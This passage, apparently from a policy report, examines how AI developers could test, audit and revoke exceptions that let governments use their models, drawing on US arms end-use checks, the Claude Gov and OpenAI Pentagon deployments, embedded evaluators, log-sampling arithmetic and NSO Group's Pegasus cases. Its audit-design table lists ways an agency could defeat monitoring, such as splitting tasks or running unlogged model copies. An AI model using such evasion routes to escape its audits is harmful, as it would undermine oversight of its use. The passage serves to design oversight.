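| Have the model choose enemy launch sites to bomb | No, and the clause forbids it anyway | Have officers choose the targets |

An untested model can also give wrong advice, so the third case is safe only if officers have enough time and information to reject that advice.

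Testers cannot fill these gaps during an attack. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, they need about 300 trials without a failure. At 10 live trials a day, that takes a month. Simulations are faster, but only live trials can show whether a simulation resembles the battlefield. Wood and Hamilton warn that testing an updated model can take longer than building the next one, and that even small changes to a model's training data can significantly alter its behaviour.

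A commander facing certain destruction might reasonably argue that an untested defence is better than none. Doctors use similar reasoning when they give a dying patient an untested drug. But the patient or their family can usually consent, and the patient bears most of the risk. An interceptor might mistake a nearby airliner for a missile, and the passengers have not consented to that risk. The commander's argument is stronger over an empty ocean than near a busy airport, but in both cases the developer has no evidence to support approving the use.

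Testing before a crisis is therefore more useful than drafting a broader clause. Wood and Hamilton propose placing military legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to give advice during development, which would speed up formal reviews. Companies would decide whether to use the advisers, so they would add no oversight. A developer could work with them to list a customer's most likely emergencies and test the model on each. The Pentagon would also need enough testers of its own, but the Arms Control Association reports that its budget request for the year proposed cutting the operational testing office's funding by two-thirds.

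## Checking the end use: what arms and export inspections find

The terms of an exception do little unless someone can find out whether the customer keeps them. The US government has the same problem with the weapons and technology it lets other countries have, so it runs three programmes of end-use checks, which are inspections of who holds a controlled item and what they use it for. Inspectors mainly look for diversion, where an item reaches someone the government did not approve. They seldom look for misuse, where the approved customer uses the item for an unapproved purpose, but a developer granting exceptions to governments has to worry mostly about misuse.

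### The three programmes

| | Blue Lantern (State Department) | Golden Sentry (Pentagon) | End-use checks (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Arms that US companies sell abroad | Arms that the US government sells or gives to other governments | Dual-use goods, such as advanced chips |
| How officials choose cases | 20 warning signs, such as an unfamiliar buyer, with no quota | A yearly count of sensitive items and a quarterly look at ordinary ones | Specialists search shipping and licence records for risky deals |
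| What an inspector does | Confirms that the buyer and the order are genuine, and may check delivery and storage | Checks serial numbers, locks and seals | Visits the buyer to see the goods and ask about their use |
| What counts against the customer | Refusing to cooperate, a bad record, insecure storage, or an order nobody can confirm | Unauthorised use, unauthorised transfer or poor security | Signs of a violation ("unfavourable") or a check the officer cannot complete ("unverified") |
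| What can follow | Officials deny or return the application, or add the buyer to a watch list | The State Department investigates and may have to tell Congress | Commerce adds the buyer to a watch list and may open an investigation |

The State Department began Blue Lantern checks on more than 390 licences and applications in fiscal 2025, up from 292 the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. It reviewed about 174,000 matches between applicants' names and its watch list, or roughly 440 for every check it began. Of the about 350 cases it closed, 27% were unfavourable. The most common reason was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In nine cases, officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed.

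Under Golden Sentry, staff at US embassies must inspect sensitive items, such as missiles and night-vision devices, every year. For ordinary equipment, they need to record only one sighting a quarter, usually while doing other work. GAO's *End-Use Monitoring in the Northern Triangle*, a study of three Central American countries, describes how staff completed one such check by looking at a social media post of a donated aeroplane and another by watching five helicopters fly at an Independence Day celebration.

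BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, reports completing 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them after shipment. The number of checks equals about 6% of the number of licence applications it processed in calendar 2025. The share of licensed exports it checked must be lower, because BIS also checks goods that needed no licence.

Few people do this work. In 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers abroad and two agents who travelled from the United States, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus. BIS made 2,988 checks worldwide in those two fiscal years. If the officers made 88% of them, as they did in 2025, each made about 120 a year. Congress has since paid for more officers.

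### What the failure rates measure

Officials choose to check the cases that worry them, so a 27% failure rate does not mean that 27% of arms buyers break the rules, and a change in the rate does not show that buyers are behaving better or worse. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reported that more than a third of Blue Lantern cases were unfavourable in fiscal 2024. A year later, the firm's headline presented the fall to 27% as an improvement in compliance, but officials may have picked different cases. The rate for South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50% in the same year, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the new checks.

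BIS drew a different mistaken conclusion from its Russia-related checks. Of 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, officers rated 544 favourable. They rated 38 (under 6%) unfavourable because they found signs of a violation, and 94 (14%) unverified because they could not complete the check. BIS told the auditors that the "almost 20 percent" with a bad result demonstrated the effectiveness of its checks. An unverified result is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't mean that officers caught anyone.

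The rate is also poor evidence that BIS chose the right shipments. Most of the specialists who selected them did not know or use the bureau's targeting guidelines. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back five years. None had carried out a risk assessment.

A developer should therefore check a random sample of a customer's use as well as the suspicious cases, and report the two separately. Suppose a police force runs 10,000 sessions a year under an exception. Reviewers read the 100 most suspicious and find 20 breaches, then read 100 at random and find one. The higher rate among the suspicious sessions suggests that the warning signs work, but only the random sample helps to estimate how common breaches are overall. The best estimate is 1%, though a sample that small is consistent with a rate of up to about 5%.

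### Visits that never happened

Some checks fail because nobody carries them out. BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Auditors found 99 still open, some after several years, and officers had never done 23 of those. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the bureau's software could not alert anyone to an overdue check.

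BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce the controls, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement. It blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses.

A completed check achieves little if nobody acts on it. BIS should have put the companies behind all 94 unverified checks in the Russia audit on its watch list, so that any future licence application would get extra scrutiny. It never added 15 of them, and it added 19 only after the auditors asked. One addition came 706 days after the check closed. For seven of the 157 checks that auditors examined in detail, staff could not find any supporting documents, not even the inspector's trip report.

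Inspectors may also have the wrong incentives. GAO found that BIS used staff from Commerce's trade-promotion agency for some firearms checks without guidance to ensure that they were qualified and impartial. A developer would create the same conflict of interest if it asked the manager of a government account to audit that account.

War makes inspection even harder. By early 2024, US officials had not properly tracked more than $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine, according to ABC 17 News' *US did not properly track more than $1 billion worth of weapons*, citing a report by the Pentagon's inspector general. The US military office in Kyiv replied that it had "no evidence of unauthorized or illicit transfer" and too few staff for a full inventory. The Spokesman-Review reported that weapons often went to the front within days of arriving, and that an official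 from the office said there was "no safe method" of counting them there.

The Pentagon adapted by giving Ukrainian personnel barcode scanners and letting Ukrainian officials report on some weapons themselves. These were sensible changes, but GAO found that the Pentagon had not formally assessed whether they worked.

An office that cannot count the weapons would struggle to notice a theft, so its lack of evidence of theft is only mildly reassuring. The inspector general had not found systematic diversion either. Defense One (2024) reports that the gaps in tracking still helped politicians such as JD Vance, then a senator, argue for ending military aid. An honest customer therefore has its own reason to want complete records.

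### When the approved customer misuses the item

Between 2018 and 2021, Guatemalan officials allegedly misused Jeeps supplied by the Pentagon. The Pentagon concluded that in one case they had used the vehicles to intimidate US embassy staff. Nobody had stolen or resold the Jeeps, so an inspector who checked only serial numbers and locations might have found no problem.

For legal reasons, Golden Sentry did not cover these Jeeps, but Pentagon officials told GAO that they would have responded the same way if it had. They also said that the programme's visits confirm custody and physical security and are not meant to verify how the recipient uses the equipment. The law requires the programme to provide reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that recipients use US arms for the purposes for which they were supplied.

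The Pentagon told GAO in writing that its inspectors are "unlikely to observe any misuse" because they do not observe military operations, and that reports of misuse are more likely to come from third parties. It said it also relies on recipients' promises and on their interest in receiving more weapons. It believes most problems are honest misunderstandings about when a country needs US approval.

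GAO said that officials do not always investigate third-party reports. In 2018, for example, a newspaper reported that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with US-made rifles. Neither department looked into whether the Pentagon had supplied the rifles.

The war in Yemen showed the same gap on a much larger scale. Between fiscal 2015 and 2021, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates obtained at least $54.6 billion in weapons, training and other help through the Pentagon, most of it purchased, according to GAO's *Yemen* (2022). Several reports found that the two countries' airstrikes and other attacks had caused extensive harm to civilians. Yet the Pentagon had not reported any possible unauthorised use of US equipment, and the State Department could not provide evidence that it had investigated any.

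This does not prove that either country broke its agreements, since an airstrike can kill civilians without being unlawful. GAO criticized the departments for not gathering the information needed to tell. Pentagon officials said they lacked guidance on reporting such incidents. The Pentagon later said that monitoring how countries use US weapons in operations was "not feasible", according to *Warren, Sanders, Lee Call on Departments of Defense and State*, a letter from three senators published by Vote Smart. The Pentagon cited the volume of weapons, a shortage of staff, lack of access to the fighting and the danger to its personnel.

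Both departments agreed to write better guidance. In August 2023 the State Department introduced a procedure for handling reports of civilian harm. Under it, officials establish whether US weapons were involved, assess the policy implications and decide how to respond. GAO closed that recommendation as implemented.

The new procedure has achieved little. After GAO reviewed it in 2025, Just Security, a law and policy site, wrote that the procedure had not led to action, or even a plan for action, in any case. State Department officials said they were short of staff and had not expected to use it in active wars with thousands of allegations. GAO's *Human Rights* also recommended a way to bring in allegations from outside groups, and reports that the department called this impractical. That reply is troubling because the Pentagon expects to learn of most misuse from outsiders.

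The Pentagon agreed to evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives enough assurance about how arms are used. Officials say a study of the programme's scope finished in 2025 and may lead to changes, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

### Why misuse is harder to prove

Diversion usually leaves lasting evidence. If a soldier sells a missile, it will still be missing when the inspector arrives. Misuse may be over in an hour, and an inspector who counts the rifles afterwards will find none missing. To prove misuse, an investigator has to know what the customer did, to whom and why, and the customer holds most of that information.

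The investigator also needs a rule specific enough to show whether it has been broken. Unless an agreement sets narrower limits, US law allows recipients to use American arms for purposes such as legitimate self-defence and internal security, and a government could describe almost any crackdown as internal security. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes a case in which the State Department looked into the suspected misuse of an aircraft and found no violation, because the sale agreement had not clearly defined the limits on its use. The ransomware exception avoids this problem by forbidding analysts to open patient records, so an investigator who finds an opened record does not need to argue about what the exception meant.

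A Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff who notice badly secured night-vision devices might not report them for fear of damaging relations with the host country. By February 2025, the Pentagon's tracking system listed 158 possible violations of all kinds. The Pentagon had learned of 12 from the news or social media and 15 from the recipients.

The State Department, which is supposed to investigate, had recorded nothing about its progress or findings on 76 of the 158 incidents. One entry concerned an anti-tank missile that an adversary had obtained. The system showed the case as closed, but the official responsible said he had never investigated it. Since 2019, the department has reported three violations to Congress, and for most other incidents it could not show that it had considered doing so. The department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which GAO lists as still open.

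These records weaken the Pentagon's argument that customers follow the rules because they want more weapons. GAO studied 12 incidents, and while those incidents were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion of new arms sales to the countries involved. Some of the incidents may have been minor, and GAO did not choose them to be representative. But a customer has little reason to fear an investigation if it sees sales continue during one.

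### What works for a model on a network

Under the State Department's *End-use monitoring* rule, Blue Lantern covers technical data and services as well as weapons, so inspectors already have authority over some exports that can't be counted. But many of the methods they use on hardware work badly on an AI model.

| Method | Would it work for a model? |
|---|---|
| Confirming that the customer is genuine | Yes, and the developer can do it before giving anyone access |
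| Counting items by serial number | Partly, because the developer can count accounts, but colleagues may share a login |
| Checking locks and seals | Only if the customer stores the model on its own machines, and even then a copy leaves no gap on the shelf |
| Visiting the site | Rarely, because an office looks the same whether analysts are translating documents or tracking protesters |
| Relying on reports from outsiders | Less well than for weapons, because outsiders seldom see the model at work |

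The last row matters most, because the Pentagon relies on outsiders to reveal misuse. A diplomat can see a Jeep parked outside an embassy and read its markings. But if the police question someone because a model ranked them as suspicious, that person may never learn that a model was involved. A developer should still give journalists, lawyers and the customer's own staff a way to report abuses, and investigate the reports. However, a lack of reports from outsiders is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would be for a weapon.

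The administrative lessons carry over more easily. Like BIS, a developer should record "unverified" as a separate result, so that a customer cannot get a clean record by refusing an inspection. It should go further than BIS by treating a refusal as a breach of the exception if it lasts beyond a fixed period, such as 30 days. Someone outside the inspection team should receive a list of overdue checks every month. If the developer also records who must act on each bad result, and by when, a finding is less likely to go two years without action.

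A developer may also be able to monitor use that weapons inspectors can't, because a computer can record what a user asked a model to do. The Pentagon gave four reasons for not monitoring operations: danger, lack of access to the fighting, volume and staffing. The first two don't prevent this kind of recording, but the other two still apply, and a government can restrict access to the records by classifying them.

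In the ransomware case, an inspector who checked only custody would find the 14 approved analysts using the right accounts and the right version of the model, even if one of them had been reading patients' files. The inspector would need the record of that analyst's commands to discover the breach.

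## Auditing model use on government networks

The Pentagon's networks hold a partial audit record of Claude Gov's use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov scores the risk of each prompt, but that Anthropic cannot see the prompts or scores and cannot alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual and the scoring system cannot block anything, so the scores can prevent misuse only if a government employee reads them and acts.

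Most of these facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic made much the same claims to the federal appeals court in Washington in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in showing that it could not interfere with Claude, but the government relied on the declaration's account of how the Pentagon tests models.

In those tests, the Pentagon and its cloud providers give each new model prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its behaviour with that of other models and people. A deployed model does not change by itself, so the results stay valid until a new model replaces it. The results are good evidence of how the model behaves, but they cannot show what people later ask it to do.

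A developer may know little about how a government customer uses its model, as the war with Iran showed. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude for work that included identifying targets. When Bloomberg News later asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

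### What OpenAI says it can verify

OpenAI says its Pentagon deployment will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", because it runs and updates its own classifiers in the cloud. If the classifiers work as described, OpenAI can detect some misuse that Anthropic could not.

"Verify" is still a strong word for what a classifier does. A classifier can flag a request to list everyone who attended a protest, but it cannot detect whether a judge approved a search or what an analyst did with an answer after copying it into another program. OpenAI also does not explain who reads the alerts, whether the alerts can leave the classified network, or whether the Pentagon can delay an update to a classifier. The contract's redacted oversight section might cover some of this.

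Blocking may also be harder to keep in place than recording, because the White House told agencies in a June memorandum not to let a company prevent the use of AI they depend on. Unlike a classifier that only records alerts, one that stops answers arguably gives a company that power.

### Who could do the auditing

A developer has several ways to check whether a government customer is staying within the terms of an exception, but the customer could defeat each of them.

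| Audit design | Who sees what | Who can edit the findings | How the customer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer monitors use | Classifiers scan every session, and cleared staff read the alerts | The developer writes them; the customer may classify them | Split a task into innocent-looking pieces, or use another company's model |
| Cleared auditors sample logs that the customer holds | Auditors read whole sessions; the developer sees only the results | The auditors write them; the customer may remove secrets | Keep some sessions out of the log |
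| An inspector general investigates | Investigators can demand logs, emails and other documents | The inspector general writes them; the department may classify them | Block the investigation or leave the office short of staff |
| A legislative committee asks questions | Members and cleared staff see what the agency gives them | The committee writes its own report; the agency decides what to declassify | Send vague or late answers |
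| Outside assessors work inside the agency | Assessors see the people and systems in an agreed scope | The assessors write them, subject to redactions | Narrow the scope or end the arrangement |

Only developer monitoring can cover every session as it happens. But it reveals much about secret operations to a private company, which earns money from the customer it is monitoring. A compromise would run the developer's classifier inside the agency's network and send its alerts to an official outside the unit, such as an inspector general. The developer would receive only a count of alerts and the result of each review. On Claude Gov, this would make the existing risk scores a useful safeguard without giving Anthropic any prompts.

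Sampling the customer's own logs depends on the order in which things happen:

1. The system numbers every session and saves it in a log that users cannot edit.
2. Each week, the agency seals the log and sends the developer its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the log that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. Only then do the auditors draw session numbers at random.
4. They read those sessions in full, alongside the case file or warrant behind each one.
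5. They send their findings to the agency's head, the inspector general and the developer on the same day.

If the agency learned which numbers had been drawn to select sessions for audit before it sealed the log, it could first alter the records of those sessions. A properly made fingerprint of the log does not reveal its text, so the agency should be able to release the fingerprint from a classified network. Sending the findings to all recipients at once prevents the agency from softening them before others read them.

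An inspector general is a watchdog who works inside a government department and also reports to the legislature. The Pentagon's inspector general already has cleared staff and legal powers that no developer could obtain by contract. But US law lets the defence secretary stop an audit involving operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it. The inspector general must then notify Congress within 30 days. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice required by law. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

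Committees can summon officials and cut budgets, but they depend heavily on what an agency tells them. Before excluding Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon had to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered. The California court found that the Pentagon sent six identical notices to various committees without that explanation, and Congress did not ask for more information.

Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. He said his office had taken over such assessments in a reorganisation. An exception should therefore specify which office audits model use under it, and make it a breach to substitute another office without the developer's agreement.

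For most exceptions, sampling by cleared auditors is the best of these designs, with the inspector general as a second reviewer. It lets the developer learn whether the customer is following the exception's terms without seeing classified material, and it does not depend on one official staying in office.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies began letting outsiders work in their offices in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

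Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data and legally privileged material. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the announcement, reports these terms.

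Redaction had an early test three weeks later, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a much wider right than the one it had announced. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

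Readers therefore got a verdict with much of its support missing, and an audit of a secret government programme would probably give them even less support. They would have to rely on the auditor's independence, which critics already question in METR's case. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, but a right to publish does not help assessors whose access has ended. A developer granting an exception can make auditor access a condition, so that the customer loses the permission if it shuts the auditors out.

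OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

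In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors examining OpenAI had "very narrow scopes" and could not read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, one of the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. A similar list would seriously weaken a customer audit, because the analyst who noticed a colleague misusing the model might not be on it.

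These assessors study the developers' own models, training and safeguards, not their customers. A METR researcher with an Anthropic laptop can see no more of the Pentagon's prompts than Anthropic can, and Anthropic can redact customer data. A developer can still borrow the rules on redaction and confirmation for an audit inside a government agency. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's assessment protocols, which also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A customer audit would need terms on all of these.

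### Checking a model without reading the prompts

Some researchers are trying to make audits possible without exposing the data. They mostly assume that the customer does not trust the company running the model. On a government network, the customer or its contractor runs the machines, so the developer is the one that needs proof.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to check which model produced an answer. The operator first publishes a fingerprint of the model. As the model writes, the system saves the numbers behind each choice of word and gives the user a fingerprint of those numbers. An auditor can later pick answers at random and test whether the promised model produced them. The saved data takes about one kilobyte per token (a word or part of a word) even for the largest open models, so a session of 2,000 tokens would need about two megabytes.

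The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also records how the operator fine-tunes (further trains) a model. Auditors rerun small samples of the record inside secure hardware. A developer could in principle use the system to find out whether an agency had retrained a model to refuse fewer requests.

These methods suit an exception that permits only one version of a model. They cannot detect misuse of that version, because it can write an illegal list of protesters as easily as a lawful report.

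The system in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to auditing use. It checks the actions an AI agent is about to take, such as opening a file or calling an online service, while the details stay encrypted. The auditor's computer runs the check without access to the readable text. The system achieved an average F1 score of 0.840 on 1,252 test cases. F1 combines the share of unsafe actions a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

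A score like that can look much worse in practice because real violations are rare. Suppose a detector catches 84% of violations and flags 16% of innocent sessions. It would score 0.84 on a test in which half the cases were violations. But among 10,000 real sessions with ten violations, it would flag about eight violations and 1,600 innocent sessions, and someone with a clearance would have to read them all.

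Zero-knowledge proofs are further from use. They let someone prove a statement about a model or its outputs without revealing the underlying data, as *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes. An agency might one day prove that every session in its log carried a valid warrant number, but this would not show that the search stayed within the warrant.

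### How many sessions to read

Auditors who read a random sample can calculate how likely they are to find a problem. Suppose a share *p* of sessions break the exception's conditions. The chance that one randomly chosen session is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* sessions are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one session in 1,000 breaks the rules, reading 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Readers also miss some violations, and if they recognise only half of those they see, they need to read about twice as many sessions for the same chance.

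| Share of sessions that break the rules | Sessions needed for a 95% chance, if readers catch every violation | If readers catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

Reviewing 3,000 sessions at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or a third of one reviewer's year. The required sample size hardly depends on how much the agency uses the model, unless the sample is a large part of the log, so auditing a big customer is practical. But if auditors find no violations in 3,000 sessions, the true violation rate could still be close to 0.1%, which is up to 2,000 violations a year for an agency that runs two million sessions.

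Random sampling works well for finding habitual misuse, but it can easily miss a single serious violation. In the hypothetical ransomware case, 14 analysts running ten sessions a day for 60 days would produce 8,400 sessions. If one analyst opened patients' records in one session, the auditors would have to read 7,980 randomly chosen sessions to have a 95% chance of finding it. They should search the whole log for commands that open those records, and use the random sample to look for problems they didn't anticipate.

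The formula assumes that the log is complete. If an agency runs prohibited work on an unlogged copy of the model, auditors will not find it by sampling the log, however large the sample. They can compare the log with something the unit does not control, such as the cloud provider's bill. If the bill covers computing for about 11,000 sessions and the log contains 10,000, the agency needs to explain the difference.

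It also assumes that every session has the same chance of selection. Auditors who pick three days and read all 3,000 sessions from them do not meet this condition, because they would miss an analyst who broke the rules on another day. If the agency chooses the sessions itself, the result can be meaningless.

The assumption most likely to fail is that a violation is visible within one session. An analyst could ask the model to clean up a file of phone locations on Monday, match the phones to names on Wednesday and write short profiles on Friday. Each request might look like ordinary office work. To catch this, auditors should also sample whole projects and read everything the model did on each. The same arithmetic applies, except that *p* is now the share of projects that break the rules. If *p* is 1%, the auditors need to read 299 projects. A small agency may have fewer, in which case they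 can read them all.

The audit's organisers can measure, rather than guess, how many violations the readers miss by planting 50 fake violations among the sessions and counting how many the readers find. If they find only 25, detecting a violation takes fewer readings when the readers move on to new sessions than when they read each session twice. If 0.1% of sessions contain a violation, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 6,000 readings with one reader per session. With two independent readers per session it takes about 8,000, even though together they would catch 75% of violations.

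### What auditors can tell the public

An auditor cannot publish a classified prompt, the target of an operation or the name of a secret unit, but could publish totals. US intelligence agencies already publish yearly estimates of how many people they target under some of their secret surveillance powers, so the government accepts that a count can be public when the cases behind it are not.

A public statement on several exceptions might read:

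The auditors examined six exceptions held by government agencies. They read 6,000 sessions, chosen at random from the combined logs, and found six that broke a condition. In four of these, analysts shared results with an office that the exception did not cover, and in the other two they used an unapproved version of the model. This suggests a violation rate of about 0.1%, though the sample is consistent with rates from 0.04% to 0.2%. The auditors found 41 of 50 planted violations, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher. One agency withheld its case files, so the auditors could not verify the purpose of its sessions. The agencies removed two passages from the full report, one of which affects its conclusions.

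This shows readers how thoroughly the auditors searched, what they found and where they failed, without revealing any operation. The last two sentences follow METR's practice of disclosing when redactions matter.

Pooling the results works less well when only one or two agencies hold exceptions, because readers can guess which one broke the rules. The auditors could delay the figures by a year or publish ranges. If the existence of an exception is secret, the auditors may have to report only to a cleared committee, and the public depends on that committee to ask questions.

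Agencies may also overuse secrecy. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. It also lets people with authorised access challenge a classification they believe is improper. Auditors with clearances could use that right, but a challenge takes time and the agency itself reviews it first.

The exception should specify, before the audit begins, what the auditors may publish. It could give the agency 30 days to remove classified information from the public statement, but should not let it alter the counts or change a finding from "unverified" to "complied". If the agency classifies the counts too, the developer should record the audit as unverified and, if the law allows, tell the public that it has no result to report.

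## Suspending or withdrawing an exception

When auditors find signs that a government customer has broken the conditions of an exception, the developer has to decide whether to question the agency, restrict its access or withdraw the exception. Companies that sell spyware or cloud computing to governments have faced this choice. In the best-documented cases, outsiders exposed the misuse, and the company could confirm only part of what they reported.

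### How NSO Group reviews governments

NSO Group is an Israeli company whose Pegasus spyware lets a government secretly read what is on a target's phone. Its contracts limit Pegasus to preventing and investigating terrorism and serious crime. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) reports 56 customers in 31 countries.

Before a sale, NSO scores the customer's country from 1 to 100, using nine outside indices of governance and human rights. It does not sell to countries that score below 25, and it keeps a list of 58 countries where it will not do business. It says that from 2021 to 2023 it rejected about 10% of potential new sales over human rights concerns, or roughly 35% by value. Israel's defence ministry must also license each export of Pegasus.

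A committee of NSO's chief executive, its general counsel and the executive in charge of client business reviews every sale. Riskier sales can go to a second committee of five, which includes the same chief executive and general counsel. NSO describes only one of the five members as independent. A developer avoids this conflict of interest by keeping its review panel separate from sales.

NSO says it cannot watch customers use Pegasus in real time and learns of most alleged misuse from journalists and human rights groups. It received 39 reports in those three years and opened 19 investigations. It suspended or terminated six customers, which cost it $57 million in revenue.

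An investigator first checks whether the accused agency is a customer and had a working system at the time. NSO can then ask for the legal basis and approvals behind the surveillance. Pegasus keeps a log that operators cannot alter, but NSO needs the customer's permission to read it. If a customer refuses to cooperate, NSO can suspend that customer and can use a "kill switch" to shut down its entire system remotely.

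On paper, these are most of the powers a developer would want. Outsiders cannot check how NSO uses them, because it does not name the customers it has cut off. Its totals are at least plausible. In 2021 NSO said it had dropped five customers since 2016, according to Motherboard, and adding the later six gives 11. Kirchgaessner (2024) reports in *NSO* that an employee later testified to a similar number, 10 cases of abuse so severe that NSO disconnected the service. NSO's January 2026 report gives no such counts, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*.

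### The Dubai case

One of those 10 cases involved Princess Haya, who was in a London court dispute with the ruler of Dubai over their two children. Her solicitor received two separate warnings of phone hacking on 5 August 2020 (McFarlane, 2021, *Re Al M (Fact-finding)*).

The first came from Bill Marczak of the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that studies surveillance. He had been monitoring the phones of an activist from the United Arab Emirates and had identified servers that he suspected of controlling Pegasus. When he looked for other victims, he found the law firm's internet address among those communicating with the servers.

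That evening, an NSO manager phoned Cherie Blair, a lawyer who advised the company on human rights, and asked her to help contact the solicitor. The manager said NSO had already taken steps to stop its software from reaching the phones again.

NSO's inquiry ended about six weeks later. It could not determine what had happened, but it recommended ending the customer's contract and shutting down its systems, according to a letter quoted by Astro Awani. A High Court judge later ruled that the ruler of Dubai had hacked Princess Haya's phone with Pegasus.

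NSO handled this case fairly well. It blocked further access first, warned the likely victims, and recommended termination without waiting for certainty. A customer that controls the evidence can make certainty impossible, so a developer that insisted on proof would rarely withdraw an exception.

### Evidence that the abuse continued

Some of NSO's other customers kept misusing Pegasus. In February 2025, Amnesty International found that someone had targeted two Serbian journalists with it. This was the third time in two years that Amnesty had documented Pegasus attacks on Serbian civil society. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus in 2026 to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, who supports the student protest movement. If one customer was behind all these attacks, NSO had ample reason to suspend it before the last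 one.

England's High Court has also found "a compelling basis" for concluding that Saudi Arabia directed or authorised the hacking of a government critic's phones, according to the law firm Leigh Day.

NSO replies that its customers operate Pegasus, that it investigates credible allegations and that its processes "may not always prevent" misuse. It credits its compliance work for a fall in reports of misuse during 2022 and 2023. But those reports depend on outsiders detecting software designed to leave no trace, so outsiders may simply have caught fewer cases.

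Critics also dispute that NSO can see as little as it says. The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* reports that, in a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp, a former employee of an NSO affiliate testified that a customer only had to enter a phone number and press "Install". An NSO executive testified that the company controlled the servers that planted the spyware and delivered the data.

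On 2 December 2026, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, wrote that NSO "had full access" to what Poland's previous government had collected with Pegasus, according to *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026). Tusk offered no evidence in the passages Starks quotes. NSO did not respond to requests for comment, but has long denied having access to the intelligence its customers gather. Amnesty makes a narrower claim, based on NSO's internal documents, that the company runs the delivery infrastructure and monitors customers' systems.

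NSO's denial could be true, because a company can run the servers without reading the messages. But a company that monitors its customers' systems has more ways to notice abuse than NSO's public statements suggest. An AI developer should state in each exception which records it can see, so that it cannot later claim it didn't know about them.

### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

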